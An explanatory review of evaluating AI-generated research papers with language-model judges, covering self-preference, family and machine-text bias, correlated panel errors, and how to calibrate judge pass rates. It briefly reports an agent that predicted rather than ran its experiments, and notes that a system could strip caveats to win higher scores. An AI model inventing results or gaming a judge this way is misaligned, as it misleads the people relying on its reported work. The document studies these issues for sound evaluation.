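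Information about the author can change a score even when the text stays the same. In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) gave four models 500 abstracts from five fields with invented CVs, some impressive and some weak. For another 1,000 abstracts, they named a famous researcher as the first author. The models scored ten qualities from 1 to 5, including the clarity of the research question, originality and grammar.

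Weak CVs lowered scores more consistently than impressive CVs or famous names raised them. Llama3-8B, the smallest model, was generally the least affected. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not significantly affected by impressive CVs but was among the models most affected by weak ones.

Because many abstracts already had top marks, Sajeva and Merialdo's detailed results cover increases only among the tenth of abstracts with the lowest initial scores and decreases only among the tenth with the highest. This selection makes both effects look larger than they are. If any change to the prompt shifts scores a little in either direction, the lowest scores will tend to rise and the highest will tend to fall, whatever the CV contains. A neutral CV would have shown how much of the change came from selection. The problem affects the paper's findings about individual qualities, but not its summary for all abstracts.

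The experiment used only abstracts and models from 2024 or earlier, though Sajeva and Merialdo cite other work that found prestige effects when judges had the full text. A generated paper has no author with a CV, but it may carry the name of the system or company that produced it, which developers can easily remove before grading.

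## Whether judges favor their own text and machine-written text

Removing a system's name from a paper doesn't stop a judge from reacting to how the text reads. A judge may favor its own output, the output of its model family (related models from the same company), or machine-written text in general. These possible biases call for different remedies. If a judge overrates only its own papers, a developer can use another judge, but that won't help if every available model overrates machine-written text. In that case, rankings of AI systems against each other could still be sound, but comparisons with human work would be wrong. Similarly, an uncalibrated judge in LitReview Arena misranked mainly the human drafts.

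### Recognition and predictability

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) gave an influential early explanation, that models favor their own text because they recognize it. They trained models on small sets of examples to get better or worse at recognizing their own summaries of news articles. A model's preference for its own summaries rose roughly linearly with its ability to recognize them, which the researchers took as initial evidence for their explanation.

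Wataoka and colleagues proposed a rival explanation the same year, that judges favor text that is predictable to them. A language model writes by choosing likely words, so its own text is usually predictable to it. If this explanation is right, a judge can favor its own text without recognizing it, and it should also favor predictable text from other sources.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested whether judges favor their own work because it is more predictable to them. Judges scored selections made by models, which removed differences in writing style. Each model selected in a distinctive way, so its own selections should have seemed most familiar to it. Judges gave their own selections higher average scores, but the difference was no longer significant after controlling for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judge. Labeling work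 as the judge's own or as another's did shift the scores.

This is evidence against predictability as an explanation, but only in that setting. A selection contains much less that a judge could find familiar than 20 pages of prose do, so predictability could still matter for papers.

### When a judge is right to prefer its own answer

A strong model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, and Zheng and colleagues (2023) couldn't rule this out. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) addressed the problem by using maths problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, which have checkable answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders.

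The study separates legitimate self-preference from harmful self-preference:

legitimate share = pairs in which the judge chose its own answer and was right / all pairs in which it chose its own answer

harmful rate = pairs in which the judge chose its own wrong answer over a right one / all pairs in which only the other answer was right

The legitimate share counts only pairs with exactly one right answer. On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest judge, had a legitimate share of 97% and a harmful rate of 86%. Both figures can be high because the model was seldom wrong when its opponent was right. Suppose 1,000 pairs have exactly one right answer, and the judge's own answer is right in 950 of them. If it chooses its own answer in all 950 of those pairs and in 43 of the other 50, the harmful rate is 43/50, or 86%, and the legitimate share is 950/993, or 96%.

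Among the eleven judges, those that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.90. But on maths and factual questions, stronger models had higher harmful rates. The harmful rate is probably the more relevant measure for generated research, because so many generated papers have serious faults, and a judge that is usually right to prefer its own work can still judge its own bad papers poorly.

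Open-ended tasks, such as following chat instructions and translating, have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the verdicts of a panel of three other models as the reference. Its measure of bias, the DBG score, is the win rate the judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives them. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama 3.1 70B, and the panel gave them 54.5%. The DBG score is therefore −2.2 percentage points, so Qwen2.5-72B did not favor its own answers by this measure.

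The panel agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons. The published win rates imply 54% agreement by chance, so kappa is about 0.43. That is acceptable for estimating an average, but many individual verdicts could be wrong. The panel may also share a bias with the judge, in which case subtracting the panel's verdicts would hide that bias.

On this measure larger models looked less biased, which seems to contradict the results on maths and factual questions. Qwen2.5-0.5B had a DBG score of 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B had 2.1 when each was compared with Llama 3.1 70B. However, judges that guessed at random would produce much the same pattern. If a tiny model's answers deserve to win 5% of the time and it judges by coin flip, it picks its own answers 50% of the time and gets a DBG score of 45. A larger model whose answers deserve to win half the time would get zero if it also judged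 by coin flip.

### Subtracting the judge's ordinary mistakes

In a January 2026 reanalysis, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues argue that a judge often picks its own bad answer because it can't judge that question well, whoever wrote the answers. A model that couldn't solve a problem is likely to have trouble grading it too.

Their baseline starts with a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than some reference answer. The judge compares the two, and the researchers record the probability it gives to its own. They then replace the judge's answer with another model's answer to the same question, one that is also worse than the reference, and record the probability again. If several such answers exist, they average the results. The remaining self-preference is the difference:

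self-preference = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer)

For example, if a judge wrongly picks its own answer 60% of the time and another model's equally wrong answer 55% of the time, only the 5-point difference needs to be explained by self-preference. Earlier methods could have attributed all 60 points to self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the baseline to four earlier studies, including the three described above that measured models' preference for their own answers or summaries. They used 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. On average, the judge's ordinary mistakes accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Of the 54 published combinations of judge and dataset, 28 still showed statistically significant self-preference, and 21 showed none or a preference for the other models' answers.

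A few of the results show how much the average conceals. The middle column comes from subtracting the published difference from the first column.

| Judge and task | Picks its own worse answer | Picks another model's worse answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, CNN news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, chat instructions | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual questions | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 |
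| Qwen2.5-72B, factual questions | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B was close to guessing. GPT-4 favored other models' inferior summaries over its own, on the kind of task Panickssery and colleagues had used to link self-recognition with self-preference. This is some evidence against the claim that recognition makes judges favor their own text, though it depends on GPT-5's judgment of which summaries were inferior.

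The 89.6% matches a simple average of the percentage reductions for 50 of the 54 combinations, excluding the four for GPT models on news summaries. Some reductions exceed 100% because the judge preferred the other models' answers. Capping those at 100% still leaves an average of about 85%. But the average weights every combination equally, and many involve small models that had little self-preference left.

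In the reanalysis, more of the apparent self-preference generally remained for the larger models, although those results rest on few examples. Llama 3.3 70B was wrong on only 58 of the factual questions in the test, and Qwen2.5-72B on 50. The models that now grade papers are much stronger than either, and the reanalysis didn't include research papers, so it doesn't show that only a tenth of these graders' apparent self-preference is real.

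Two wrong answers may not be equally bad, and a model may find its own wrong answer convincing because it repeats the same reasoning error while judging. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only replacement answers that made the same mistake as the judge's own, and the results were similar but less precise. This is a good check for maths, but it is much harder to apply to papers, which can fail in many ways at once.

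The baseline also doesn't establish that uncertainty causes the ordinary mistakes, although the paper describes them that way. A judge that was confidently wrong about a question would favor both bad answers and produce the same small difference. For someone choosing a judge, the size of the total error matters more than whether it comes from self-bias, because a judge with no bias toward itself can still pass bad papers from every source.

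### Preference for the judge's model family

A judge that never scores its own output may still favor related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) isolates this possibility by using judges that never grade their own answers, so a judge and a writer can overlap only by belonging to the same model family. It cites one study that found same-family preference in grading with rubrics, and another that found judges favor models that behave like them. If similar behavior affects scores, company names are only a rough guide to which judges are independent.

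In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, rewriting papers with two GPT models raised reviewer models' scores by an average of 0.45 points out of 10. The increase tended to be larger when the reviewer was GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 than when it was Claude Sonnet 4.5. This would fit a preference for text from the reviewer's own model family. But no Claude model rewrote any papers, so the GPT reviewers may just respond more strongly to any rewriting. Distinguishing these explanations would require models from both families to rewrite the same papers and review all the rewritten versions. The vendor comparison in *Beyond fabrication* was also inconclusive.

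### Generated papers in a simulated conference

*LLM-REVal* tests more directly whether judges favor machine-written papers. It collected 100 human-written ICLR papers on ten topics and gave the papers' keywords to a research agent, which searched the literature, developed an idea, planned experiments and wrote a paper. To save time, the agent predicted its results instead of running the experiments.

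A second agent then simulated peer review. Three reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 10, simulated authors replied, the reviewers revised their assessments, and an area chair added a score. Papers that averaged at least 6 were accepted.

| | Average score | Accepted | Won against the paper with the same keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 5.94 | 49% | 26% |
| Generated papers | 6.21 | 78% | 66% |

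The score gap is only 0.28 points, but it produces a large gap in acceptance because both averages are close to the cutoff. DeepSeek models both wrote and reviewed the papers, so the reviewers may have favored text from their own model family. That can't fully explain the pattern, because it also appeared with GPT-4o, Qwen3 and a Gemini 2.5 model as reviewers.

Invented results could also explain the score gap, even if judges have no preference for machine prose. An agent that predicts its own results can report a clear improvement in every paper, whereas human researchers have to report what happened. A judge that sees only the manuscript cannot tell invented results from real ones, and it would be right to prefer the stronger results if they were real.

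To check whether people agreed with the judge, the researchers took the 15 pairs in which it had scored the generated paper furthest above the human one. Human annotators preferred the human paper 56.7% of the time and the generated one 33.3%. These percentages fit 30 judgments, split 17 to 10 with three ties, which could easily be chance. These were also the pairs in which the judge was most likely to have overrated the generated paper. The check is therefore decent evidence that people didn't share the judge's strong preference in those pairs, but weak evidence that they preferred human papers overall.

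A polishing test avoids the problem of invented results by having a language model reword human papers paragraph by paragraph, with instructions to keep the content. The average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 when the model had polished 40% of the text, a rise nearly as large as the original gap between human and generated papers. Some of the rise may be deserved, since polishing can make a paper clearer, but it suggests that wording alone could explain much of the gap.

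In the next stage of the simulation, a model rewrote the rejected papers in response to their reviews and resubmitted them, for up to six rounds of review in total. Every generated paper had been accepted by the third round, while 5% of the human papers were still not accepted after five revisions. Rejected papers tend to score higher on a second review even without changes, because some were unlucky the first time. But the revisions also helped, as human annotators found improvements on 81 of the 174 problems that rewriting could have fixed.

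The human papers that kept failing were often about critical subjects, such as bias, risk, attacks on models or the limitations of existing methods. Human papers with more negative words in their abstracts tended to score lower. Generated papers discussed such subjects in a more positive tone, and those with more negative words tended to score higher. *LLM-REVal* concludes that judges penalize critical statements.

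That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is only correlational. Papers about limitations may differ from other papers in many ways, such as by evaluating existing methods instead of proposing new ones. The paper also describes the persistently rejected work as valued by human experts, although the original ICLR reviewers scored it about 5 out of 10, which is middling. Rewording the same abstract in a critical and a positive tone would test the claim properly.

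### When people also prefer the machine-written text

A judge that prefers machine-written text may also be right. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared reviews of papers rather than papers. They collected 134 human reviews of 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality as high or very high, so the reviews were unusually good.

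Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts, and GPT-5.5 compared each AI review with the human one. King and Worthington chose a judge from a different company so that it would not favor text from its own model family. A review won only if the judge preferred it whichever review came first (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). GPT-5.5 ranked the AI review higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the criterion. When it could also read the manuscript, it preferred the AI review overall in at least 132 of 134 pairs.

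This result alone could reflect the machine-text preference that *LLM-REVal* describes. But *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that three former journal editors also compared ten pairs each, without knowing that one review in each pair was machine-written, and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. Even if the 30 judgments were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 95%, though that whole range favors the AI reviews. The AI reviews also made about a third as many incorrect claims as the human reviews. They kept their advantage when King and Worthington compared only reviews of similar length, and when a model rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. A preference for machine phrasing is therefore unlikely to explain most of the result.

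Heng Li, who writes a research blog, disputes both sets of judgments in *Is AI review better than human review?* (Li, 2026). He argues that AI models think alike, so a GPT model's verdict on a Claude model's work isn't independent. He adds that the editors hadn't read the manuscripts as closely as an author or a dedicated reviewer would, so they couldn't judge the reviews' scientific depth. *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) reports a related criticism, that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects.

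The objection about depth seems strong, because a fluent review with many specific comments looks helpful to someone who doesn't know which comments matter. The objection is less damaging to the error counts, which don't depend on the editors' impressions. Li's point about AI judges is also a good one, but it can't explain why the editors reached the same verdict.

Li also cites mixed evidence for his claim that authors and reviewers generally don't consider AI reviews better than human ones. In one 2026 study he describes, authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. But at AAAI-26, a large AI conference that gave authors an AI review alongside the human ones, survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, though they also found them more likely to overemphasize minor issues and contain technical errors.

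These results don't transfer directly to generated papers, because a review can be useful if it lists many correct problems, which language models do well, while a paper has to report work that was actually done. The study does show that a judge's preference for machine-written text doesn't by itself establish a bias. Researchers also need verdicts from people who know the subject, or a version of the text that differs only in style.

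### What the usual remedies remove

Excluding judges from the writer's model family removes preference for a judge's own output and most family preference. It can also exclude the most accurate judge, since strong problem-solvers tend to be strong judges. If a benchmark compares systems from every major company, papers from different companies need different sets of judges. Judges can differ a lot in severity, as they did in ResearchArena, and comparing their scores would then cause a larger error than the bias that exclusion was meant to remove. Having every judge score every paper, and reporting same-family scores separately, makes it easier to see whether exclusion changes the ranking.

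Evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before answering, and that models trained to reason at length chose them least often. But when Roytburg and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning with their baseline, it reduced self-preference for some judges and increased it for others, notably the Qwen models. These results are compatible if reasoning mainly reduces ordinary mistakes, because judges would then choose their own wrong answers less often without becoming more even-handed. In *Beyond the Surface*, one 32B reasoning model had a DBG score of 4.8, compared with 2.6 for an ordinary model built from the same base and 0.6 for another reasoning model. Developers shouldn't assume that a reasoning model is free of self-preference.

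Paraphrasing both texts into a common style looks more promising. In the same study, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the answers of two Llama models in one lively style, and the DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 for the smaller model and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the larger one. Si and colleagues took a similar precaution before their experts compared human and generated ideas. For papers, the rewriting model should belong to a different family from the models being compared, and someone has to check that the paraphrase hasn't altered the claims. Paraphrasing doesn't remove differences in content. If a judge favors generated ideas because they are more elaborate, as GPT-4o did with unusual uses for a shoe, a faithful paraphrase will keep the elaboration.

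### Why a mixed panel keeps a shared error

A panel of judges from different companies dilutes a bias that only one member has, but not a bias they all share. Suppose each of three judges adds 0.6 points to any machine-written paper, plus 0.3 points if the paper comes from its own model family. A paper from one of the three families gets 0.9 extra points from one judge and 0.6 from each of the others, for an average of 0.7. Averaging reduces the family bonus from 0.3 to 0.1, and papers from all three families receive the same total bonus, so comparing them with each other is fair. Human papers remain at a disadvantage because every judge adds 0.6 points for machine-written text, and adding more judges with the same preference would not reduce that average.

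Judges also tend to make mistakes on the same items, which makes a panel less informative than its size suggests. If every pair of judges has the same error correlation ρ, a panel of k judges is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average ρ of 0.206 for ten open-weight judges comparing pairs of answers, so the panel was worth about 3.5 independent judges. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.391 and were worth about 2.2. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ. Even an unlimited number of judges like these would be worth only about 4.9 independent ones in the first case and 2.6 in the second.

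Unanimity is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Using judges from different model families helps somewhat. In the ten-judge study, the average error correlation between different models was 0.24 in one comparison, while two Qwen judges that differed only in training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. But changing the family, the prompt or the seed did not eliminate shared errors. Neither study used research papers, so the exact numbers may not apply to them.

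The closest evidence for papers comes from *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, where AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and 0.15 with human scores. This suggests that the AI reviewers share some standard that human reviewers don't. If they agreed only because they all measured quality well, they should also agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, and two human reviewers' scores in Jiang and Ng's ICLR data correlated at 0.41. The comparison is rough because the two sets of papers differ and the 0.15 seems to come from only 60 papers. Averaging the AI reviewers' scores would make the panel follow any such shared standard more consistently.

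## How to calibrate a judge before trusting its scores

Judges that share a preference can agree with one another and all be wrong, so a developer has to measure their errors against an outside standard. Developers usually use a calibration set, a sample of papers that both experts and the judge have graded. It shows how often the judge passes bad papers and fails good ones, and a developer can sometimes use those error rates to correct the scores.

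### Defining the target and grading a sample

The developer first has to choose a separate target for each of the judge's scores to estimate. "Paper quality" is too vague, because two experts could grade it differently without either being wrong. A target specific enough to check would be the share of a system's papers, on a fixed list of topics, that two specialists would accept for a particular workshop.

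Experts should then grade a random sample of the papers that the judge will score, without seeing its verdicts. If they grade only the papers with the highest machine scores, as at Agents4Science, they can't tell how many good papers the judge rejected. The experts should also grade separately before they settle any disagreements. Their separate grades show how closely they agree with each other, and a judge can't be expected to match them much more closely than that.

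Good generated papers may be so rare that a random sample contains hardly any. If 5% of papers deserve to pass, 100 graded papers will include about five good ones. If the judge passes four of those five, its sensitivity could be from about 28% to 99%. In *Into the Unknown*, no submission was valid, so a sample of any size would have contained no good papers. A developer could ask researchers to repair some generated papers and add them to the sample, but would then have to assume that the judge scores repaired papers as it does other good ones.

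### Agreement in an audit of 21 judges

The largest test of judges so far covers 21 models from nine providers. In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments on three public benchmarks, none of which contains research papers. MT-Bench has human preferences between chat answers, JudgeBench has pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table shows five of the judges. Position bias is how far the share of verdicts for the first answer is from 50% when the judge sees every pair in both orders.

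| Judge | Agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Position bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.44 | 0.58 | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 19.2 |

On MT-Bench, kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points lower than percentage agreement for every judge. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Chance agreement, to which Norman and colleagues attribute the gap, can explain only part of it. If guessing matched the human verdict half the time, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, not 0.51. If it matched a third of the time, kappa would be 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the percentages leave out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa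 seems to include them. Kappa is still worth reporting, but it should cover the same items as the percentage.

Kappa has a drawback for generated research, because it falls when one verdict is rare. A judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 has a kappa of 0.80 if half the papers are good, but only 0.43 if 5% are good. Sensitivity and specificity are therefore easier to compare between samples with different shares of good papers.

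The ranking of judges also depends on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. The 21 judges' kappas on MT-Bench range only from 0.38 to 0.51, so small differences can move a judge several places. But Llama's drop from 0.47 to 0.28 is large, and a developer who had picked it for its MT-Bench score would have chosen a poor judge of whether answers are correct. Research papers differ from both benchmarks at least as much as the benchmarks differ from each other.

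### Repeating runs and swapping order

Repeat runs can't detect an error that the judge makes every time. Qwen 3 8B had a repeat reliability of 0.992, the highest in the audit, but also the largest position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and the second-largest position bias.

Voting over several runs, as in *Into the Unknown*, helps only if the errors vary between runs. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the errors mostly didn't vary. The correlation between errors on repeated votes was at least 0.94 for the Qwen3 judges and about 0.7 for the MiniMax ones. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

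Comparative judges should also be shown every pair in both orders. Even MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges in that study, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order changed. Harder material seems to make this worse. Among the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for order effects, the median share of reversed verdicts was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed a smaller share on JudgeBench.

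Software faults can look like bias too. In one experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the program recorded a vote for the first answer whenever it couldn't read a judge's first-round reply, and it didn't log how often this happened. Accuracy rose by up to 32 points when two judges debated, but without the log nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate. A developer should save the raw replies and report how many the program couldn't read.

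Norman and colleagues recommend a minimum protocol with five steps:

1. Report kappa beside any percentage agreement.
2. Run every pair in both orders and report position bias.
3. Repeat the evaluation at least three times, without reusing saved replies.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If repeat reliability exceeds 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 10 points before calling the judge reliable.

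These five steps are a sensible minimum for choosing a judge, but a developer could complete them all without any expert reading a generated paper. The limit in the last step is also loose, since a judge that picked the first text 59% of the time would meet it.

### Editing the calibration papers

The audit's protocol leaves out length because all 21 judges showed very little verbosity bias, but its measure can miss a preference for padding. It is safer to pad some of the calibration papers, restyle others, and check that the scores don't change.

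Stable scores aren't enough, because a judge that ignored the science would also give them. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. They made some edits that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as changes of wording or format, and others that changed the correct verdict, such as extending a result from one river basin to all basins. Human annotators decided the direction of each verdict-changing edit. With the cutoffs set so that the judges kept their verdict after about 94.5% of the harmless edits, they changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered.

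The judges were about 12 percentage points better at noticing when a claim had been broadened to cover more cases than when it had been made more certain. This is worrying because judges also gave lower scores to hedged versions in the rewriting experiments on full papers. A system could therefore remove a necessary caveat, gain points for confidence and probably not lose any for overclaiming. A developer can test for this by deleting caveats from some calibration papers and, separately, removing an experiment that a main claim depends on. Each change should lower the paper's score.

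The calibration set also needs a check. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that simple models given only surface features, such as length, reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public test sets, including 67% of the human votes in MT-Bench. If length alone predicts the experts' grades of generated papers almost as well as the judge does, the judge's agreement with the experts is weak evidence that it assesses the research.

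### Correcting the pass rate

Once the developer knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, correcting a pass rate takes one line of algebra. The judge passes some good papers and, by mistake, some bad ones:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

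and therefore

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate the prevalence of a disease from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for language-model judges.

If a judge passes 62% of a system's papers, and the calibration set gives a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.60, the estimated share of good papers is (0.62 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.22 / 0.50, or 44%. This matches the observed pass rate: if 44 of 100 papers are good, the judge passes about 40 of them and about 22 of the 56 bad ones, for a total of 62.

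This judge overstates the pass rate whenever the true rate is below 80%, the point at which its two kinds of error cancel out. Since few generated papers seem to be good, the raw rate from a lenient judge will usually be too high. The correction applies only to the total and doesn't show which 22 of the 62 passing papers are bad.

### The interval around a corrected rate

Sampling error enters the corrected rate in two places: the papers that the judge scored, and the calibration papers used to estimate its error rates. If the judge scored n papers, and the calibration set has g good papers and b bad ones, the variance is approximately

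[ observed × (1 − observed) / n + (1 − true)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / b + true² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / g ] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Suppose the judge in the example scored 200 papers and the calibration set has 50 good and 50 bad papers. With the small-sample adjustment that Lee, Zeng and colleagues use, the 95% interval runs from about 21% to 65%. Scoring thousands more papers with the judge would still leave a margin of about 17 points either way, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the calibration set.

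A small denominator is the main source of trouble because it magnifies errors in the observed rate. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.60, the denominator is 0.50, so an error of 2 points in the observed rate becomes 4 points in the estimate. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.55, the denominator is 0.15, and the same error becomes about 13 points. With the same sample sizes, the margin of error would be about 80 points either way, which makes the estimate useless. When the denominator is zero, the judge passes good and bad papers equally often, and no correction is possible.

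It may be better to use expert grades alone. If experts graded 100 randomly chosen papers and found that 44% were good, the margin of error would be only about 10 points, much smaller than with the judge and the correction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculated that if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 before the corrected estimate can be more precise than the same number of expert grades used directly, even with unlimited machine grading. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

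A method called PPI++ combines the experts' grades with the judge's. It starts with the experts' average and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's pass rate on all the papers and its pass rate on the ones the experts graded. The worse the judge, the smaller the adjustment. In the example, with 100 expert grades and a very large number of machine grades, the margin of error would be about 8 points, slightly smaller than with the expert grades alone. But the graded papers have to be a random sample of the papers under evaluation. The simpler formula still works if the calibration set has a different share of good papers, as long as the judge's error rates are the same, so it suits anyone who wants to calibrate a judge once and use it repeatedly.

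### Applying the correction to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer

The reviews that Zhang and colleagues collected for ResearchArena show what can happen when the calibration papers are of a different kind. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting 76% of the accepted ICLR papers, 52% of the rejected ones and 41% of Claude Code's. If the conference's decisions count as correct, sensitivity is 0.76 and specificity is 0.48. The estimated share of acceptable Claude Code papers is then

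(0.41 + 0.48 − 1) / (0.76 + 0.48 − 1) = −0.11 / 0.24 = −46%

A share can't be negative. One possibility is that almost none of the papers are acceptable and sampling error pushed the estimate below zero. Claude Code wrote only 39 papers, and the difference between 41% and 52% could be chance. With negative values cut off, the 95% interval for the share of acceptable papers runs from zero to about 41%, so this calculation doesn't even establish that the papers' quality is low.

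The other possibility is that error rates from human papers don't apply to generated ones, and the results for the other systems make this very likely. A judge with these error rates should accept at least 52% of any collection, because it accepts 52% of bad papers and a larger share of good ones. Yet the Stanford reviewer accepted 22% of the papers from FARS, 13% of Codex's and 5% of Kimi Code's, which are too far below 52% to be chance. The reviewer evidently rejects bad generated papers more often than it rejects the papers that ICLR turned down, perhaps because many rejected ICLR papers are competent work that narrowly missed acceptance.

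The correction therefore can't recover the true rate for any of these systems. A new calibration set of generated papers might, but it would need enough good papers to measure sensitivity. If there are no good ones, the developer can still use the bad ones as a baseline. When a judge passes new papers no more often than papers experts have already found to be bad, there is no evidence that any of the new ones are good.

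### When one calibration set can serve several systems

A judge's error rates on one system's papers may not hold for another's, so reusing them to save on expensive expert grading is risky. Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 ResearchArena papers deserves acceptance. If they are right, every recommendation to accept was a mistake, and the Stanford reviewer's specificity was 59% on Claude Code's papers, 87% on Codex's and 95% on Kimi Code's.

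Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the reuse of one calibration set across several systems and compared J, the denominator of the correction (sensitivity + specificity − 1), between them. The correction divides any mismatch in error rates by J, so a smaller J makes the resulting error larger. If nearly all of a system's papers are bad and the borrowed specificity is 5 percentage points too low, the estimated share of good papers is 10 points too low when J is 0.50 and 21 points too low when J is 0.24.

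Fiedler tested this on exam questions with known answers. Mistral Large judged answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Correction, one shared calibration set | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
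| Correction, a separate set for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, a separate set for each model | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but correcting with the shared calibration set put it 33 points behind Qwen, with an interval that excluded zero. This was worse than not correcting. J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, which was a clear warning. Using separate calibration sets removed the false confidence but gave an interval too wide to use. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead.

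The maths result is more troubling because the shared correction showed a clear lead for Qwen when the models were practically tied. The calibration had looked shareable, since the interval for the difference in J included zero. Fiedler concludes that a small difference in J is necessary for sharing a calibration but not sufficient.

The judge's sensitivity and specificity should also each match across systems, because two systems can have the same J but different error rates. Suppose sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity is 0.60 for one system's papers, and they are 0.60 and 0.90 for another's. J is 0.50 for both. If 44% of the second system's papers are good, the judge passes 32% of all its papers. Correcting that pass rate with the first system's error rates gives an estimate of −16% good papers instead of 44%.

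One calibration set can serve several systems only after experts have graded some papers from each and found that the judge's error rates are similar across them. Most of the saving in expert time comes later, when the same judge scores more papers from those systems. A new judge or prompt can change the error rates, so the developer should test it on the papers already graded, which takes no extra expert time. But when a paper-writing system is updated, experts have to grade some of the new version's papers.

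### Whether a judge can replace a human grader

Experts often disagree so much that no single grade is a safe standard. A replacement test handles this by checking whether the judge does as well as one of the human graders. For each grader in turn, it compares how far the judge and that grader are from the other graders on every text. The judge gets a small allowance for being cheaper. With an allowance of 15 percentage points, for example, the judge can still match a grader if it is closer to the others on 45% of texts and the grader is closer on 55%, provided there are enough texts to rule out a gap of more than 15 points. The judge passes if it matches or beats at least half of the graders.

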